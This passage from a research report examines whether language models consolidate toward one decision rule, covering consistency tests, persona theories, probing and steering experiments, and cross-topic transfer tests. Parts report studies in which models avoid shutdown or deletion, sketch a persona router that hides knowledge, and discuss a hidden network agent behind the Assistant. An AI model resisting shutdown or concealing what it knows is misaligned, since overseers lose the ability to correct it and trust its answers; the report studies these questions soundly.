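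To choose between the pairs, an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one, that people usually choose better options over worse ones but make some random errors, rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent planners. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their models' answers is based on an assumption of this kind, that each answer results from comparing two fluctuating utilities. A good fit shows that the answers are compatible with that assumption, but not that the network compares utilities.

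Another way to choose between the pairs is to look at the algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but her program could show which is right. If it estimates the odds from her cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behavior and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants him to win. We can read her program this way only if we know what its variables stand for.

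### Is one rule more compact than many habits?

The best reply in defense of consolidation is that a single compact rule would explain coherent answers to many varied questions, while separate habits would produce them only by a remarkable coincidence. Each additional coherent answer should therefore make the single rule more likely.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a formal version of this idea. It describes a system either as a device, by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimizes. The method starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate which kind of description better predicts the system's behavior. In one version, each additional bit in a description halves its initial weight, so shorter descriptions have an advantage.

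A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as short as the goal, "keep the temperature near the target". For the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the goal is far shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a long list of weights. Yet "it wants to win at the game of go" predicts much of the network's play.

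This conclusion does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Orseau and colleagues fix the planner in advance. They make the normative assumption that agents take a best available action except for occasional random errors. Their conclusion also depends on how an observer weights the possible devices. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a similar comparison but approximates the devices by sampling policies uniformly, without favoring short ones.

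The Go example also shows a gap in the compactness argument. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network can play well without searching through possible continuations. So a goal can be the shortest description of a system's behavior even if the system doesn't work out which acts would achieve that goal.

The stored ranking is a harder test for the reply. There are 500! ways to rank 500 outcomes, so storing one ranking takes log₂(500!) bits, or about 3,770, while a table with an answer for every pair takes 124,750 bits. Compactness is therefore a good reason to prefer the ranking to the table. But a program that stores a 16-bit utility for each outcome takes 8,000 bits, more than the ranking. On a fixed list of outcomes, compactness gives no reason to prefer "take the option with the higher utility" to a stored ranking.

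A stored ranking grows as outcomes are added, reaching about 8,530 bits for 1,000 outcomes. A program that calculates each utility from a description of the outcome, such as the number of lives saved and the money gained, does not have to grow. Coherent answers about outcomes unlike anything in a model's training data would therefore be evidence against a stored ranking. The held-out questions of Mazeika and colleagues do not provide this evidence, because the pairs are new but the fitting procedure has already ranked the outcomes in them.

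A network is unlikely to contain a list of the outcomes that researchers wrote for one study. More plausibly, it could have learned from its training text that poverty is very bad and a kayak is a modest pleasure, and rank each outcome by such associations. To challenge this system, a tester would need outcomes that these associations do not cover.

Even where the compactness argument succeeds, it supports a weaker conclusion than consolidation toward one decision rule. A method of scoring any outcome from its description is only a utility function, and a network that has one might still weigh risk differently from topic to topic. Predicting majority opinion is also a compact solution for a language model, because the model is already trained to predict what people write. If training favors short solutions, it may favor reusing that ability over developing a separate rule for choosing.

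### Other reasons for scores to rise

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models' MMLU accuracy rises, even across model families. They suggest that the models learn similar values because their training text overlaps.

A shared decision rule would not explain this convergence, because two networks with the same rule can value opposite things. If the models were predicting common human judgments, that would explain both the convergence and the fall in cycles. Suppose most people rank the outcomes the same way, and a model gives their answer to each pair with probability q, independently of its other answers. A triad then forms a cycle with probability q(1 − q), and two such models agree on a pair with probability q² + (1 − q)².

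| Accuracy q | Chance that a triad is a cycle | Chance that two models agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 68% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 98.0% |

As the models learn more about human opinion, their cycles disappear and their answers converge, with no change in how they decide. Real errors would cluster between outcomes that people value almost equally rather than occur independently. Such errors produce fewer cycles than independent ones, so a model could reach a 1 percent cycle rate with lower accuracy. The convergence suggests that the contents of the training data account for part of the trend in coherence, but it doesn't prove that models predict opinion, since they could also have absorbed similar values from the same text.

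Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to repeat its own response to a clean prompt when that prompt is wrapped in additional text, such as an attempt to flatter or trick the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested four variants of consistency training on five models. The models' average accuracy on three tests of mathematics, common sense and truthfulness changed little after training. A developer can therefore make a model's answers more consistent with little loss in its other abilities.

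Those two methods mainly affect framing invariance, but developers can also target transitivity. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question-answering model that said a sparrow is a bird and birds have feet, but a sparrow does not have feet. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) added questions that follow logically from the existing ones to the training data, and penalized inconsistent answers. The penalties that Andrews proposes would discourage inconsistent choices in the same way, without specifying what the model should value.

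Coherence can also improve when nobody aims for it. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also contradicted one another less.

After training of this kind, a high score is weaker evidence of a single rule. Suppose developers train the three-habit system to stop contradicting itself by penalizing every cycle in its answers. The system might learn one way to trade lives against money, or it might learn a few exceptions that cover the questions in the training set. Either way, it would pass a test made of similar questions.

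### Trade-offs that depend on the topic

A model can rank outcomes coherently and still weigh one consideration against another differently across topics. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested such trade-offs in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the stated goal of maximizing its points. In five versions of this game, picking 3 also had a bad consequence for the model: less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the consequence from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at each level.

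Mikaelson and colleagues tested 48 pairings of a model with a category. They counted a trade-off as coherent if the model's choices changed either smoothly or in one clean switch as intensity rose. Five pairings met this standard, 17 showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed no trade-off.

They describe three patterns of deciding:

- GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to intensity in all six categories, which Mikaelson and colleagues take as a sign of a general mechanism for weighing competing aims.
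- The Claude models reacted strongly to particular threats and little to others. Claude Opus 4.1 changed its choice as soon as the intensity of deletion rose above zero, but at no level of shutdown or restricted capabilities.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no stable way of trading points against consequences.

Two separate habits, one for deletion and one for everything else, would produce the second pattern, but so could a single rule if the model considered deletion terrible and shutdown harmless. A model that always picks 3 also shows no trade-off, yet its choices are perfectly coherent and follow the instruction to maximize points. So the 26 pairings without trade-offs can't all be counted as incoherent.

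The figure of five also depends on a strict standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices about restricted capabilities shifted by 100 percentage points as the intensity changed, but they counted as a weak trade-off because the shift was neither smooth nor a single switch. With 50 answers at each level, one stray answer can break a pattern that otherwise moves in one direction. The experiment is stronger evidence that models respond very unevenly to different consequences than that they lack preferences.

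Mikaelson and colleagues also asked whether one instrumental aim could explain the results. A model maximizing its points over many rounds would avoid shutdown and deletion so that it could keep playing. They repeated the game but told the models it was the final round, which removes that motive. The models' choices did not change as pure point maximization would predict. This is evidence against one simple candidate for a single rule, though there were only ten answers at each level.

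### How far a high score should move us

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a high consistency score deserves. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that before seeing any scores, we give a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a network applies one decision rule to all its choices. If it does, it gets a high score with probability 0.95, allowing for some noise. If it doesn't, it gets a high score with probability 0.6, because stored rankings, compatible habits, predictions of majority opinion and consistency training can all produce one. After a high score, the probability of a single rule is

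(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 0.28

The score raises the probability of a single rule only from 0.20 to 0.28. If we knew that the developer had trained the network for consistency, we might raise the 0.6 to 0.9, and the probability of a single rule would then be about 0.21. A second high score on a similar list of outcomes would add little, because a system that passed the first test without a single rule would probably pass the second in the same way. To bring the probability to 0.7, we would need a result that networks without a single rule produce only about one time in ten.

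## Could the coherence belong to a persona and not to the network?

Even if better evidence showed that one decision rule produces a chat model's answers, that rule might belong to a persona and not to the network. A chat model usually answers as a helpful AI assistant, but the same network can also answer as a pirate, a tax lawyer or a villain. If the rule belongs to the assistant character, the network might produce its other characters' choices in other ways, and then it would not have consolidated toward one rule.

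### Characters and the network that produces them

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns to simulate many different personas during pre-training. It learns to predict how documents continue, and to continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some model of the speaker's beliefs, aims and manner. Post-training then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In their account, this mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished chat model behaves.

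The idea goes back at least to *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022, and to *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Beckmann and Butlin point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that this early picture could suggest that a language model contains no lasting individual, only a network quite unlike a person and a series of short-lived characters. The newer account gives more weight to the one character that developers cultivate.

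Marks and colleagues support their account with experiments on training. A model trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for may also start to express a wish to harm people, but this does not happen when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. They explain that the two kinds of training suggest different characters, because someone who hides flaws in code is probably malicious, while someone who supplies them on request is only following instructions. These results matter for consolidation because training on one narrow habit changed many other choices at once, which either a single rule with new values or a change of character could explain.

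### Three views of what lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chat model. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, preferring some future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred states. They describe a range of views, each of which has implications for consistency scores, though their post is not about those scores.

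On the operating-system view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The engine has no aims. A weaker version of the view allows small additions to the engine, such as a filter that removes sexual content. If this view is right, a persona's choices are about as coherent as the character the network has learned to simulate. Personas can differ in their decision rules as well as their values, since a good simulator would reproduce both an actuary's and a gambler's way of handling risk. The persona that appears is the one that best fits the text so far.

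On the router view, post-training also creates a simple mechanism for selecting personas. For example, if developers train a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention, even though no persona has that aim. The network's contribution would be the pattern of switching. In another example, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character lies but the system still hides what it knows.

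On the masked-shoggoth view, the network is an agent, which internet illustrations depict as a tentacled monster called a shoggoth. It plays the Assistant for its own reasons, which may be nothing like human reasons, and it could stop playing it. If this view is right, we would expect different personas to break character in the same direction whenever the network's own aims were at stake. But an agent with erratic aims could still play a very consistent Assistant, so even on this view we could infer little about the agent from the Assistant's consistency score.

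| View | Choices within one persona | Choices across personas | Which persona appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | As coherent as the simulated character | Values and rules can both differ | The one that best fits the context |
| Router | As coherent as the simulated character | Values and rules can both differ | The one that serves the goal of post-training |
| Masked shoggoth | As coherent as the performance | Shared departures that serve the network's aims | The one that serves the network's aims |

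Intermediate cases are also possible. Another humanlike persona might be playing the Assistant, or the network might be simulating a whole story whose plot pushes the Assistant in some direction.

### How coherent personas can produce a cycle

Condorcet's cycle can also arise among the personas of one network. Suppose a network plays an assistant who ranks three options A, B, C; a poet who ranks them B, C, A; and a trader who ranks them C, A, B. Each persona's choices are transitive, but if each persona gives a third of the answers, the pooled choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

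If the tester samples one answer to each question and the persona changes at random between questions, the chance that three answers form a cycle is (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third, compared with one quarter for a fair coin. A tester who didn't know about the personas would conclude that the model was incoherent, although every answer came from a coherent persona.

The majorities form a cycle only while each persona gives less than half of the answers. Suppose the assistant gives 45 percent of them, the poet 30 and the trader 25. Then A beats B with 70 percent, B beats C with 75 percent, and C beats A with 55 percent. Now suppose post-training raises the assistant's share to 55 percent and lowers the poet's to 25 and the trader's to 20, without changing how any persona chooses. A then beats C with 55 percent, so the cycle disappears and the majorities match the assistant's ranking.

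Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice prompt names no character, so it presumably brings up the default persona, the Assistant, most of the time. More capable models may show fewer preference cycles partly because the Assistant appears more reliably. That would be a kind of consolidation in which persona answers, not in how the network decides.

### Different values, same rule

Personas can also rank outcomes in opposite orders and still follow the same rule. Suppose a village can gain a clinic, stay as it is, or lose its well. The Assistant values these outcomes at 1, 0.6 and 0, while a villain values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. Each can leave the village as it is or flip a coin to decide whether it gains the clinic or loses the well.

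If both maximize expected utility, both value the coin flip at 0.5. The Assistant leaves the village alone, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the villain flips the coin, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Because their utilities are exact opposites, they disagree about every choice in which either has a preference, including choices between lotteries.

Now suppose both use Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p². Each values the coin flip at 0.25, so both leave the village alone. They have opposite values, but they agree here because they are both averse to risk.

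We therefore can't infer whether two personas share a decision rule from how similar their utilities are. The personas in this example follow the same rule even though their utilities have a correlation of −1. The two travelers in the report's first section had identical utilities for three cities but handled risk differently. For the network to have consolidated toward one decision rule, its personas would have to turn beliefs and values into choices in the same way, whatever they valued.

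When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express fear, it stopped gambling almost entirely. If a frightened speaker counts as a different persona, this suggests that personas in the same network can treat gambles differently. But the choices alone can't show whether the decision rule changed, because fear might only have made a gamble's lowest payoff, $10 or $0, seem worse.

### A value direction that several personas share

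Researchers can also compare personas by looking at a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether different personas use the same internal representation of how good an option is. They mainly used Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. They offered it two tasks at a time, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it chose. From these choices they fitted a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues.

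They then trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from activations, on the activations at the end of each task's text. This probe predicts a task's utility as a weighted sum of its activations. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further a task's activations lie along it, the higher the predicted utility. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the fitted utilities. The correlation was still 0.83 when the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic.

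The researchers trained the probe without any persona prompts, so it captured only the Assistant's preferences. They then had Gemma play six other characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a sadist called Damien Kross. They fitted new utilities for each character and applied the Assistant's probe to the activations from each character's prompt.

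The sadist, whom the researchers call the evil persona, is the most informative comparison. His utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the probe captured only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should also correlate slightly negatively with his utilities. Instead the correlation was 0.243. The probe therefore captured something about his own preferences, although a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in them. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other personas. In all 42 pairings, a probe trained on one persona predicted another persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did.

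In a related test, the probe scored benign replies an average of 4.52 points higher than harmful ones when there was no persona prompt, but scored harmful replies 1.15 points higher under the sadist's prompt. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, which encodes what a conversation is about, still scored the benign replies higher. The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the reply. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

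Gilg and colleagues also used steering, which means adding a direction to a network's activations to see whether its behavior changes. They added the Assistant's value direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six prompted personas, the share of choices in favor of a task rose from about 5 percent when they steered against it to about 95 percent when they steered toward it. The mean swing was about 90 percentage points, and individual personas ranged from 81 to 96. The team chose the final range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory.

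Two results count against the idea that the direction represented obedience to the persona prompt instead of value. Steering could make the sadist persona pick a benign task over a harmful one, which goes against its prompt. The transfer between personas also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where training had built eleven characters into the weights, so no persona prompt was needed.

The results were much weaker in the larger Qwen model. A probe predicted its preferences accurately, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering had little effect in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. The swing was at most 0.06 at strengths like those used on Gemma, and at most 0.17 at much greater strengths. The researchers also trained a version of this model to be a sadist. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the trained sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Gilg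 and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent the preferences of different personas in a shared space, while larger models represent them separately. If so, sharing would decline with scale, which is the opposite of what consolidation predicts. But two negative results on one model are weak evidence for an effect of scale, especially since the Qwen model's architecture also differs from Gemma's.

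The team then looked for a preference that didn't depend on the persona. If one agent lay behind all the characters, a probe's errors might lean toward that agent's preferences. They tested this on 30 pairings of personas that excluded the Assistant. Once they controlled for the tested persona's true utilities, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona the probe was trained on, and at only 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they controlled for both personas in a pairing, what remained resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and Aura's and the strategist's to about the same degree. They found no clear sign of a common preference. But they compared the predictions only with the preferences of the personas in the study, so they could have missed an agent whose preferences resembled none of these.

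### Why a shared direction is not yet a shared rule

Two personas could value their options by different rules even if the network represents those values along the same direction. Offered $40 for sure or a coin flip between $60 and $30, a persona that averages payoffs takes the coin flip, while one that looks only at the worst payoff takes the $40. If the network represents both personas' values along one direction, a single probe will read both correctly, and steering will push both personas toward whichever option the experimenter favors, even though they choose differently without steering.

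Gilg and colleagues offered their personas only tasks, with no stated gambles. An expected-value persona and a worst-case persona treat options with certain outcomes the same way, so the experiment could not distinguish these rules.

The direction may not be where the network makes its choices either. When the researchers removed it from Gemma's activations, 1 to 2 percent of the choices changed, compared with 4 to 25 percent when they removed a random direction. So although adding to the direction can change a choice, the network can choose without it. The researchers think the simplest explanation is that the network spreads the computation over many other directions, but they add that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to reveal much.

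Still, the results count against each persona having an entirely separate mechanism for valuing options. Personas that shared a decision rule would probably also share some way of representing value, so the finding makes a shared rule a little more likely. But it is equally consistent with a network that simulates many characters and reuses what it knows about liking and disliking.

### The Assistant's place among the personas

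In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and averaging the activations for each role. In all three models, the dimension along which the roles differed most ran from ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters to evaluators, consultants and similar professionals. The default Assistant was close to the professional end of this dimension and somewhere in the middle of the other leading ones.

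The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average activations and those of the other roles. Steering away from the Assistant along it made the models more willing to take on another identity. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In base models, steering toward the Assistant produced more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the claim that post-training builds the Assistant out of characters that the network could already simulate.

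Models also drifted along the axis during simulated conversations. Coding and writing help kept them near the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona.

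Researchers found that short, well-defined requests kept models in the Assistant persona. A choice between two outcomes is such a request, so consistency tests probably sample a model's choices where its default persona is most stable. A model might contradict itself very rarely on these tests but choose quite differently after a long, emotional conversation.

Some of the Assistant persona persists when a model plays another character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma-3-4B's default Assistant with four role-played personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with characters in stories the model wrote. The comparison uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

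The role-played personas kept many features that produce Assistant-like behavior. One of these, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 percent of the samples for the Assistant and for each of the four personas. In the middle and late layers that the team studied, such features were essentially absent from the stories. But the personas became more distinct deeper in the network. The Assistant and the four personas shared 24 of the selected features at the early layer and only nine at the late one.

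Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep an Assistant core, while story characters do not. The setting partly explains this contrast, since only the personas talk to a user they can help or comfort. The study also used a small model and four personas, none of them hostile, and it sampled replies to emotional messages rather than choices between options. Still, anyone who finds the same decision rule in several role-played personas might be seeing the Assistant's rule each time. Characters in stories would make a better comparison.

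This is consistent with Gilg and colleagues' finding that the Assistant had no special influence on the other personas' preferences. A network could keep the Assistant's manners in every role without keeping the Assistant's preferences among tasks.

### What the model adds to a character's choices

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped each of 40 stories and scripts partway through and let one of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the main characters from there. At each important decision, they also recorded what the model did without the character's persona description, when it had only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line by means such as force, threats or deception. Another judgment, made without seeing the action, specified which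 steps the persona description supported.

One analysis covered 2,824 decisions by characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were. In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model's action without the persona already fell within the range that the persona supported. The persona clearly changed the action to fit its description in only 7 to 18 percent of decisions, depending on the model. A character can therefore seem faithful to its description mainly because the description matches what the model would have done anyway.

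The model's default choice was less forceful than the persona called for at about one decision in six, and more forceful at about one in ten. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. One character's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. But she backed down at a decision that called for force, as the model did without her persona.

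Zhang and colleagues infer that the model limits how far a character will go. They report that when the persona called for crossing a line, actions fell short 20 percent of the time, compared with at most 3 percent when it called for yielding, holding or pressing. The scale exaggerates this difference. Crossing a line is the top step, so any error or random variation there counts as falling short, whereas actions can't fall below yielding, the bottom step. Characters followed calls to cross a line 80 percent of the time, but calls to yield only 67 percent. The default's caution and the unresolved endings are better evidence of a common tendency.

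That restraint could come from a decision rule that all the characters share, such as an aversion to risk. It could also come from a value, such as a dislike of harm, or from a filter that blocks extreme acts whoever the character is. Even the operating-system view allows such a filter. The stories can't show which explanation is right, because the forceful acts in them tend to be both risky and harmful.

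### Whose choices does a consistency score describe?

Before we can call two choices inconsistent, we have to decide whether the same chooser made both. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates for what has a language model's apparent beliefs and desires. It could be the model, meaning its architecture and weights. It could be a virtual instance, which is the model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware. They also propose two candidates based on personas, one being a persona within a single instance and the other a persona of the model that can recur across conversations.

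Beckmann and Butlin favor the virtual instance among the candidates earlier philosophers proposed. Some critics argue that only the transcript psychologically links one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network's attention mechanism also carries internal information forward from earlier words. By their count, Llama 3 70B's prediction at the 101st token (a word or part of a word) draws on 64,000 such links. Still, they think neither persona-based candidate can be easily dismissed.

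The meaning of a low cycle rate depends on whose preferences are being measured. Mazeika and colleagues sent each comparison as a separate prompt, so each answer came from a different virtual instance. A cycle takes at least three answers, so no single instance could have produced one. The rate measures agreement among thousands of separate choosers if the preferences belong to virtual instances, but one chooser's consistency if they belong to the Assistant as it recurs across conversations.

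The reasoning also risks being circular. The philosopher David Chalmers lists coherent beliefs and desires among the marks of a good candidate, and he rejects the model partly because its behavior varies so much between contexts. This is a sensible way to look for minds, but if we choose the subject because it behaves coherently, we can't then present its coherence as a discovery about the network. The consolidation claim is about the network, so a fair test has to include the personas that make its behavior vary.

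### Which views the evidence favors

Marks and colleagues report evidence on both sides of this question. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they were part of a computer file. More generally, they rarely see signs of coherent aims in post-trained models outside chat transcripts, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. In another test, a user says that a coin flip will decide the Assistant's next task, with heads meaning a dice problem and tails a plan for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, it assigned a much higher probability to the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically assigned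 about 50 percent to each.

The network was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences were affecting text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. This counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which the network only predicts plausible text. It also fits poorly with a decision rule that takes beliefs and values as separate inputs, because the Assistant's preferences affected the prediction of how a coin would land.

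Marks and colleagues give several possible explanations for the result. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, which would fit the shoggoth view. It may have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant. Or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, which they consider compatible with the operating-system view. They don't think their observations do much to settle which explanation is right.

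The later studies slightly favor a relaxed operating-system view. The network seems to simulate many characters using partly shared mechanisms, and some of the Assistant's traits and caution carry over into other roles. The masked shoggoth view has the least support, since Gilg and colleagues found no persona-independent preference, but an agent that played every role faithfully would produce the same result. The router view is almost untested because it concerns which persona appears, and in most of these experiments the researchers assigned the personas. The drift that Lu and colleagues observed fits a network that follows the context, but a router responding to the user's messages could also produce it.

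How much of the coherence belongs to the persona could also change with training. Networks can learn to play Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect much heavier post-training to create more opportunities for agency outside any persona. In their experience, however, the persona account did not become a worse guide to behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

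On any of these views, consistency scores from the default persona support a claim about the Assistant more directly than one about the network. Extending the claim to the network would require evidence that personas with different values weigh risk and the consequences of their acts in the same way. The shared value direction and the shared caution are compatible with that, but both could exist without it.

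## What behavior would show a single rule at work?

Evidence for a single rule has to come from choices that the rule predicts and its rivals don't. Stricter consistency tests, such as the ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues, can't provide this evidence, because choosers with different rules can pass them.

### Choices on which the rules disagree

The most direct test uses discriminating choices. Suppose rules A and B disagree on 20 items, and a chooser who follows either rule slips on 10 percent of items, independently of the others. A model gives A's answer on 18 items and B's on two. The probability of those answers is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² if the model follows A and 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9² if it follows B. The ratio of the two is

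(0.9 / 0.1)¹⁶ = 9¹⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵

Twenty answers therefore favor A over B by almost two quadrillion to one. When the rules agree on an item, they give the model's answer the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and even a thousand such items would leave the odds unchanged.

These huge odds depend on the slips being independent. Twenty rewordings of one memorized puzzle, such as Newcomb's problem, may provide little more evidence than one item, which gives odds of 9 to 1.

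The researcher also has to write down each rule's predictions, and its assumptions about the model's values and beliefs, before seeing the answers. Otherwise a surprising answer to the Allais pair, for example, could count either as risk weighting or as expected utility with regret added afterwards.

Even a lopsided ratio shows only how the rules on the list compare with each other. Suppose the model gives A's answer on 12 of 20 items and B's on the other eight. The odds favor A by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, but a model that followed A with a 10 percent error rate would make eight or more errors in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 items, so neither rule describes this model. If A instead predicts 18 of the 20 answers, it fits well, but a third rule that predicted all 20 would be favored over A by 81 to 1.

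The pattern of a rule's wrong predictions matters too. Suppose a model gives rule A's answer on 19 of 20 items about money and rule B's answer on 19 of 20 items about medicine. Neither rule covers all the model's choices, and it probably has a different habit for each topic.

### Transfer from one topic to another

If a model uses one decision rule for every topic, a researcher should be able to learn how it handles risk in one topic and predict its choices in another. Suppose a model's choices between money gambles fit Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p². Under a single rule, the same r should also fit its medical choices, however it values the medical outcomes.

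Let full recovery be worth 1 and no improvement 0. Suppose the model is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and an 80 percent chance of full recovery with no improvement otherwise. With the risk weighting r(p) = p², partial recovery is worth 0.8² = 0.64. A treatment that brings full or partial recovery at even odds is then worth 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.73. The model should rate that treatment as equal to about an 85 percent chance of full recovery, because 0.854² is about 0.73. An expected-utility maximizer with the same first answer would value partial recovery at 0.8 and the treatment at 0.9, so it would answer 90 percent. If the model also answered 90 percent, it would not be weighing risk in medicine the way it did with money.

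Under the rival hypothesis, each topic has its own risk parameter. Separate parameters always fit the original choices at least as well as a shared one, so a fair comparison needs new choices. If the shared parameter predicts those equally well, there is no need to assume separate habits. The strongest evidence for a single rule would be a shared parameter with an unusual value. A model could have learned to average payoffs separately for money, medicine and scheduling, because textbooks teach it widely, but separate learning would be unlikely to produce the same unusual curve in all three. The same design could also test for a shared rule across personas, by fitting r to the Assistant's choices and using it to predict a villain's.

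*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on flying a drone, triaging patients and investing. In each task, the model rated the danger and then chose an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

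Luck is an unlikely explanation, because random rankings would agree this well less than once in 2,000 attempts, even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out. But a stable ranking is weaker evidence of a single rule than a parameter that transfers between tasks. If every model were twice as bold when flying, the ranking would stay the same, but predictions from the investment task would be wrong. The models did not keep the same order across tasks in their sensitivity to danger (how sharply their actions changed as their danger ratings rose).

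Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, came closer to a full transfer test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z, the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient was ill. They then predicted whether the model would act, for example by ordering a test:

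log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Here t is the probability above which acting is the better choice, α is the model's general bias toward acting, and β is how sharply the model switches from not acting to acting around t. With α = 0 and β = 2, a model that assigned the patient a 30 percent chance of illness would act about 75 percent of the time when t was 20 percent.

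Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from two areas and used them unchanged to predict choices in the third. The predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the most capable models' choices. For weaker models, the shared parameters did much worse than parameters fitted to each question separately.

The prompts conveyed the threshold t in three ways. For a t of 20 percent, they stated the threshold, made a missed case four times as costly as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won four points or lost one. An expected-value maximizer acts in all three versions when the probability p is above 20 percent. A risk-weighted chooser with r(p) = p² might obey the stated threshold, but her cutoff would differ in the other two versions. She values the bet at −1 + 5p², so she takes it only when p is above about 45 percent. In the cost version, she values acting at −1 + p² and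 not acting at −4 + 4(1 − p)², so she acts when p is above about 13 percent.

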